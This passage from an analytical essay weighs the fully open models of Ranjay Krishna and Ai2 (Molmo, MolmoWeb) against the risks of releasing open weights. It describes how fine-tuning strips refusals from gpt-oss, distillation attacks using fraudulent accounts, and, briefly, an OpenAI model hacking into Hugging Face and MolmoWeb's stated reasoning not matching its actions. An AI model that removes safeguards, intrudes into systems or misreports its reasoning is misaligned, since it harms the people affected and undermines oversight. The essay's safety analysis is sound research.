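Krishna claims that closed models took up pointing after Molmo, which would extend its influence beyond the researchers who say they used Ai2's work. Closed models can point now, and Van Brunt and colleagues describe Gemini 3 Pro as the best proprietary model at locating things in video.

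Molmo came first, but that doesn't show that Google or OpenAI copied it. Pointing is useful for robots and for agents that click on web pages, so several companies had reasons to develop it anyway. Better evidence would be a company's statement that it used PixMo, an account from someone who worked on one of the models, or a closed model that repeated peculiar errors from Ai2's pointing data. Krishna has offered none of these in his reported remarks. Outsiders can't confirm his claim by searching the companies' training data for PixMo, because the companies keep that data secret, a practice he objects to.

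### The move to Microsoft and the money behind Ai2

Ai2 can give its models away because outside funders pay for them. Its main funder is the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation created under instructions Paul Allen left. In March 2026, GeekWire reported that the fund was replacing Ai2's overall annual grant with money for specific proposals. People familiar with the matter expected the fund to favor applications of AI over building open foundation models. A spokesperson for the fund said that Ai2's mission was unchanged and that the fund was still developing its strategy. Ai2's programs for 2026 were already fully funded.

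The same article reported that Microsoft was hiring Krishna, Hajishirzi and Ali Farhadi, who had just stepped down as Ai2's chief executive, for its Superintelligence team. By May, GeekWire had counted at least ten former Ai2 staff at Microsoft, including the core of the Olmo team. Bill Hilf, the chair of Ai2's board, said in March that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit".

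GeekWire did not quote Krishna on why he moved. Hilf said that Farhadi wanted to work at the extreme frontier of AI, but Krishna may have had different reasons. Heater's interview with Krishna, published on 1 April after the news, was about his work at Ai2. No later public statement by him on openness is known, and we can't conclude from his taking a job at Microsoft that he changed his mind. The departures show how much fully open models depend on a few skilled people whom richer companies also want to hire.

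The US National Science Foundation and Nvidia are also large funders of Ai2. They committed $152 million over five years to a project in which Ai2 builds open models for science. Nvidia is contributing $77 million and has a commercial reason to do so, since it sells chips used to train and run such models. The project's computing cluster came online in May 2026.

Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) estimates that in "some cases" exploratory work accounts for 82 percent of a training effort, with the rest going into the final model. If developers published that work, others wouldn't have to repeat it. The figure is the closest anyone at Ai2 has come to quantifying Krishna's argument that openness speeds up research. But it is an internal estimate, and it measures how much work others could reuse, which may be far more than they actually reuse.

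Ai2 has kept releasing models since the departures. MolmoAct 2, released on 5 May, succeeded in 87.1 percent of trials on a set of real-world tasks with a robot arm, compared with 45.2 percent for Physical Intelligence's pi-0.5. The robotics company Cortex AI also ranked MolmoAct 2 first of five models on two-armed tasks, though Ai2 had hired Cortex AI for the test and Cortex AI had helped assemble the training data. Without further training, the model works on only three kinds of robot setup. It plans 10 to 30 movements at a time and can't adjust partway through if it hits something.

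MolmoAct 2 provides little evidence of whether Ai2 can manage without the people who left. Ai2 had been testing it with partners since early in the year, so much of the work was probably done before they left. One partner, a Stanford gene-editing laboratory, began its pilot before the public release, so the pilot isn't evidence of what that release made possible.

Molmo 3 is a better test because it came out on 3 December, more than eight months after the news about Krishna. It can estimate how far away an object is and find the same point from several camera angles. Ai2's *Molmo 3* reports that the model beat Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra at judging distance and the orientation of surfaces in the institute's own tests. Ai2 released the weights, training data, code and 11 new datasets together. Earlier that week, Ai2 had released Olmicro, five small language models with checkpoints from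 throughout their training.

All these models are small. The largest Molmo 3 model has 8 billion weights, while the first Molmo family went up to 72 billion. Ai2 has shown that it can still produce fully open models that lead at particular tasks, but it hasn't solved the problem Hilf described of how to pay for open models on the scale of the largest closed ones.

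## The risks of open models and how his case meets them

Krishna has often described what researchers gain from open models. He has made no known public statements on how people could misuse them, the fact that a release is permanent, or whether some models are too dangerous to publish. The lack of statements doesn't tell us what he thinks. His team built small models for images, video and robots, while the debate over dangerous releases is mostly about biology and hacking, so reporters had little reason to ask.

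Krishna came closest to addressing these risks in August 2025, when he told The AI Economy that because MolmoAct shows its planned path before it moves, a person could stop the robot if the path looked wrong, or steer it by changing the path. MolmoAct predicts the path as a series of points in the camera image, then generates arm movements to follow them. This is a useful protection against mistakes, but a closed model could offer it too, and it doesn't help when the person watching the robot wants to do harm.

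A displayed plan is also less useful when it doesn't match what the model does next. Gupta and colleagues, who included Krishna as principal investigator, reported that MolmoWeb's written thoughts sometimes don't match its actions. For example, a thought might describe typing text and pressing Enter when the agent only presses Enter.

Their paper also contains the closest thing to a safety argument for openness in Krishna's co-written work. They call secrecy about training especially concerning for agents that act on the open web, because people can trust such agents only if they can audit them. This argument concerns agents that fail or behave unexpectedly, and the paper's main text doesn't discuss deliberate misuse.

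Ai2 did take precautions, but mostly in its own online demo. When it announced MolmoWeb, the agent that Tanmay Gupta and colleagues built, it said the demo visits only approved websites, rejects unsafe requests and won't type into password or credit card fields. It also said that these limits are not part of the model, so anyone who downloads MolmoWeb gets it without them. In The AI Economy's *Ai2 Launches MolmoWeb to Challenge Closed Web Agents with Open Source* (2026), Gupta advised people running their own copies to avoid giving it tasks that involve passwords or card details. That protects careful users from accidents. Ai2 says on the model's download page, *MolmoWeb-8B*, that it is intended for research and education, but the Apache 2.0 license listed there lets people use, modify and sell it.

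### Why a release is permanent

The owner of a closed model can watch what people ask it, suspend accounts, fix a fault for every user at once, or withdraw the model. The developer of an open model can do none of this for copies people have already downloaded. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the spread of risk from released weights as irreversible and the safeguards on open-weight models as relatively easy to remove.

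The safeguards are weak because developers usually add them after pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when a model learns most of what it knows from an enormous amount of text. Training the model later to refuse dangerous requests changes when it uses that knowledge but leaves most of it in place, and further training can undo the refusals.

OpenAI measured how much this matters before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They first trained the larger model to stop refusing unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell to nearly zero with little or no loss of general ability. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

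In biology, the altered model did slightly better than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one of four internal tests and worse on the other three. On four tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average. It scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, a leading open-weight model of the time, when both could browse the web. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its high-risk threshold, and Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little to what people could already download.

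That conclusion seems reasonable for gpt-oss. The team hadn't given the rival open-weight models the same extra training, so it probably overstated gpt-oss's lead over them. But OpenAI was assessing a model it wanted to release, and the result doesn't cover the much stronger open-weight models that followed. The most general finding is that refusal training offers almost no protection once a determined and well-funded attacker has the weights.

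Closed models are not secure either. The policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that leading American companies monitor for misuse with "mixed success". Yoav Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, gave the best reply in defense of closed models, although his own research at Cornell depends on open ones. He compared a closed model's imperfect safeguards to keeping a pistol in a locked cabinet instead of on a table. He also pointed out that when an OpenAI model hacked into the model-sharing site Hugging Face in 2026, the site had a company it could hold responsible.

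### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

If refusal training is so easy to undo, a developer could try to keep the model from learning the dangerous material at all. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text with documents related to biological threats removed.

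Their filter had two stages. Software first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, and more than 90 percent of the collection passed. A small language model then classified the flagged documents to determine which to remove. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training. In the strictest version, the team skipped the second stage and removed all the flagged documents, about 8 percent of the pretraining documents.

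The filtered models did much worse on questions about biology that could be relevant to weapons, but no worse on unrelated tests. When the team tried to teach them the missing material, the models still resisted learning it after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

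Filtering did not stop a model from using dangerous information it was given, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that a second safeguard helped, but nothing they tried withstood an attacker who combined further training with supplied documents. The models were also small, and the test questions were harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge.

OpenAI's results with gpt-oss look less encouraging. The company filtered out some hazardous biology text and roughly halved several other biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI hadn't halved, and found little difference in their biology scores. A model can learn a subject from half of a very large dataset, so this result is consistent with O'Brien and colleagues' findings. It suggests that a developer has to remove nearly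 all of the relevant material, and that a claim to have "filtered" the data means little without details.

The best safety argument for Krishna's kind of openness is that outsiders can check how well a subject was filtered out of the training data, though he isn't known to have made this argument. With only the weights, they can test a model on the filtered subject and try to teach it that subject. If the model fails, they can't rule out that better questions or longer training would have succeeded. With the data, they can also look for what the filter missed. Such gaps are likely. Spiesberger and colleagues found that standard filters missed nearly all the reworded test questions in Olmo's training data, and a list of suspicious words could miss reworded biology in the same way.

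O'Brien and colleagues published their code, models and training data, so other researchers can check their work. Researchers could check Ai2's Olmo language models the same way, but not the Qwen model inside MolmoWeb.

A precise record of what a developer removed could help someone looking for that material. Developers could restrict access to the most sensitive part. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, built their word list from 24,453 biology documents that researchers have to apply to see. A release with that exception would fall slightly short of Krishna's definition of open, but outsiders could still check nearly everything that matters.

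### What an 8-billion-weight model adds

Nearly any useful tool can do some harm, so a model's potential for harm is a poor guide to whether releasing it is a mistake. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed assessing marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what closed models and existing technology already make possible. As *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarizes the method, an assessor describes a specific threat and the existing risk and defenses, looks for evidence of added harm, asks how hard that harm would be to defend against, and states the remaining uncertainty.

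Members of the group had to explain to readers of their blog, AI Snake Oil, that "marginal" here means additional, not small. When they applied the framework to earlier research on cyberattacks, biological weapons and other threats, they found too little evidence to say how large the marginal risk was.

MolmoWeb is a good test case because it acts on websites instead of only describing pictures. A fraudster might want to use such an agent to create fake accounts or post fake reviews in bulk. The table shows the percentage of ordinary web tasks that MolmoWeb and other agents completed in tests reported by Gupta and colleagues.

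| Agent | WebVoyager (general browsing) | Online-Mind2Web (tasks on 136 sites) | DeepShop (shopping) | WebTailBench (varied tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, open-weight | 66.8 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 22.4 |
| Fara-7B, open-weight | 73.5 | 34.1 | 26.2 | 38.4 |
| MolmoWeb-8B, fully open | 78.2 | 35.3 | 42.3 | 49.5 |
| Gemini computer-use preview, closed | 88.6 | 57.3 | 62.0 | 63.0 |

The fraudster could already download an agent nearly as good at general browsing, though MolmoWeb was clearly better at shopping and at the varied tasks. Someone running a private copy can also make several attempts at each task. When the team gave MolmoWeb four attempts and counted the best, its WebVoyager score rose to 94.7 percent. But websites' existing defenses, such as limits on new accounts and checks for automated visitors, apply to every agent in the table. The marginal risk of MolmoWeb's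 weights is probably small, although no known published study has measured it.

Surveillance is the first risk to examine for Molmo 2, because the model is unusually good at finding things in video. Conventional tracking software can already follow people across a scene, but a model that takes requests in everyday language would make this easier for someone without technical skills. This adds to the risk, though probably only modestly.

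The data and recipe add little for the fraudster, who only needs a working agent. They are more useful to someone training a different agent. In an experiment with an earlier version of the dataset, a model trained on a tenth of the data scored 63.2 on WebVoyager, compared with 68.5 for one trained on all of it. A company could therefore use a small part of the collection to improve an agent based on a much larger model. Publishing the data probably does more to speed up the development of web agents in general, for good and bad uses, than to make MolmoWeb itself more dangerous.

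### Where the answer changes

The most powerful open-weight models are now far larger than anything Krishna's team released. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, 350 times as many as MolmoWeb-8B. Releasing the weights of such a model would add a great deal of risk if it could give real help with a biological attack and the only other models able to do so were closed ones that usually refuse.

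The recipe would also matter more. An individual planning an attack could use the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) but couldn't afford to repeat its training. A government or large company could afford to, and might use the recipe to build a stronger model. Developers who release only weights avoid some of this risk by keeping their data and methods secret. Krishna's definition of openness would require them to publish both, and he doesn't appear to have said whether he would apply it to frontier models.

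Capable agents raise a similar problem even in smaller models. When Ai2 announced MolmoWeb, it listed preventing irreversible actions and protecting financial transactions among the unsolved questions, and argued that openness lets more people work on them. That argument is good for releasing an agent that fails at many tasks, but weaker for one that can reliably commit fraud, because anyone who downloads it can ignore any solutions researchers find.

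Marginal risk is also an incomplete guide when models improve quickly. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a long series of releases could each add a little risk and pass the test while the total risk grows. An assessment can go out of date too, since people may later connect a released model to better tools or documents that its developer never tested it with.

### The open-weights letter and its critics

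On 24 July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies published a letter urging the US government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. Microsoft coordinated the letter, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists more than 270 signatories by 3 August. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI signed, although they sell mostly closed models. Ai2 is not on the list. Krishna had been reported to be joining Microsoft, but he isn't known to have had any part in the letter.

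The signatories accept that developers lose control of released weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. Their best reply is that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of similar ability that they can inspect and adapt, and that many teams will find more faults than one company can.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which did not sign, replied that attackers might gain more than defenders. In biology, for example, he said someone might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while vaccines and other defenses take years. He said he had never sought a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and welcomed proposals to exempt less capable models built by startups and universities.

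Amodei has the stronger argument on biology, because being able to inspect a model doesn't help anyone make a vaccine faster. The signatories' argument is more convincing for software, where a defender who finds a flaw can often fix it quickly. Amodei is one of the letter's most prominent critics, but the exemption in the rules he proposed would probably cover Krishna's models, including Molmo.

James Landay, a director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, also criticized the letter, but because he wanted more openness. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), he said that people who can download a model but can't see what it learned from have "open distribution" instead of an open model. They can run it, but they can't properly test or challenge its developer's claims. This is very close to Krishna's position, although the institute's standard would accept a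 thorough, auditable account of the training data in place of the data itself.

The filtering research supports Landay on one important point, since outsiders need the data to check what a developer left out. But his reported remarks don't address the fact that nobody can recall a released model. A full account of how a developer built a dangerous model would help researchers understand it, but it wouldn't remove the copies already in circulation.

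### Faster research and a slower frontier

On 28 July, four days after the open-weights letter, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The aim was to be able to slow development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

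This is in tension with Krishna's complaint that secrecy slows AI progress. Someone could hold both views by wanting more open research on small models and a way to slow development of the largest ones. But methods often work at both scales, so if developers published complete recipes for their best models, companies outside any agreement to slow down could use them to catch up.

Openness could help with pacing too, because governments can't enforce a limit without knowing what companies are training. But a company could show its records to inspectors without publishing them, so this supports disclosure more than full openness. In a statement quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI said it hoped to develop pacing tools with other laboratories and "the open-source community".

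### Distillation as a security complaint

Krishna objects to distillation on scientific grounds, while closed laboratories complain about security and competition. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It argues that the resulting models are unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards, and that distillation helps Chinese companies get around US limits on chip exports.

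The security argument has some merit, because a developer can copy a model's abilities without its refusals, and nobody can withdraw the weights once they are released. But Anthropic also has a commercial interest in stopping cheaper competitors, and counting exchanges doesn't show how much the other companies gained. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Bahrad Sokhansanj (2026) argues that policymakers should find out how much distillation contributes to the threat before they restrict it. The open-weights letter defends distillation as a normal way to improve models and says the law should deal only with unlawful copying.

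Artzi raised a harder question for supporters of open models, which is who would pay for progress if distillation stopped. If the best open models do depend on distillation, closed companies are paying for much of their progress. Krishna's approach only partly answers this, since paid annotators could replace a closed model at describing images but did much worse at browsing the web.

MolmoWeb also shows why the volume of use is a bad test of wrongdoing. The recordings that Ai2 made with Gemini agents contain about 1.2 million steps, each of which required at least one reply from Gemini. Anthropic attributes 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, roughly an eighth as many. Nothing suggests that Ai2 used false accounts, and *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, distinguishes authorized distillation from adversarial distillation. But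 Anthropic has already tightened its checks on educational accounts and security research programs because distillers had used them to gain access to its models. If other companies do the same, university groups may find it harder to build open agents the way Ai2 built MolmoWeb.
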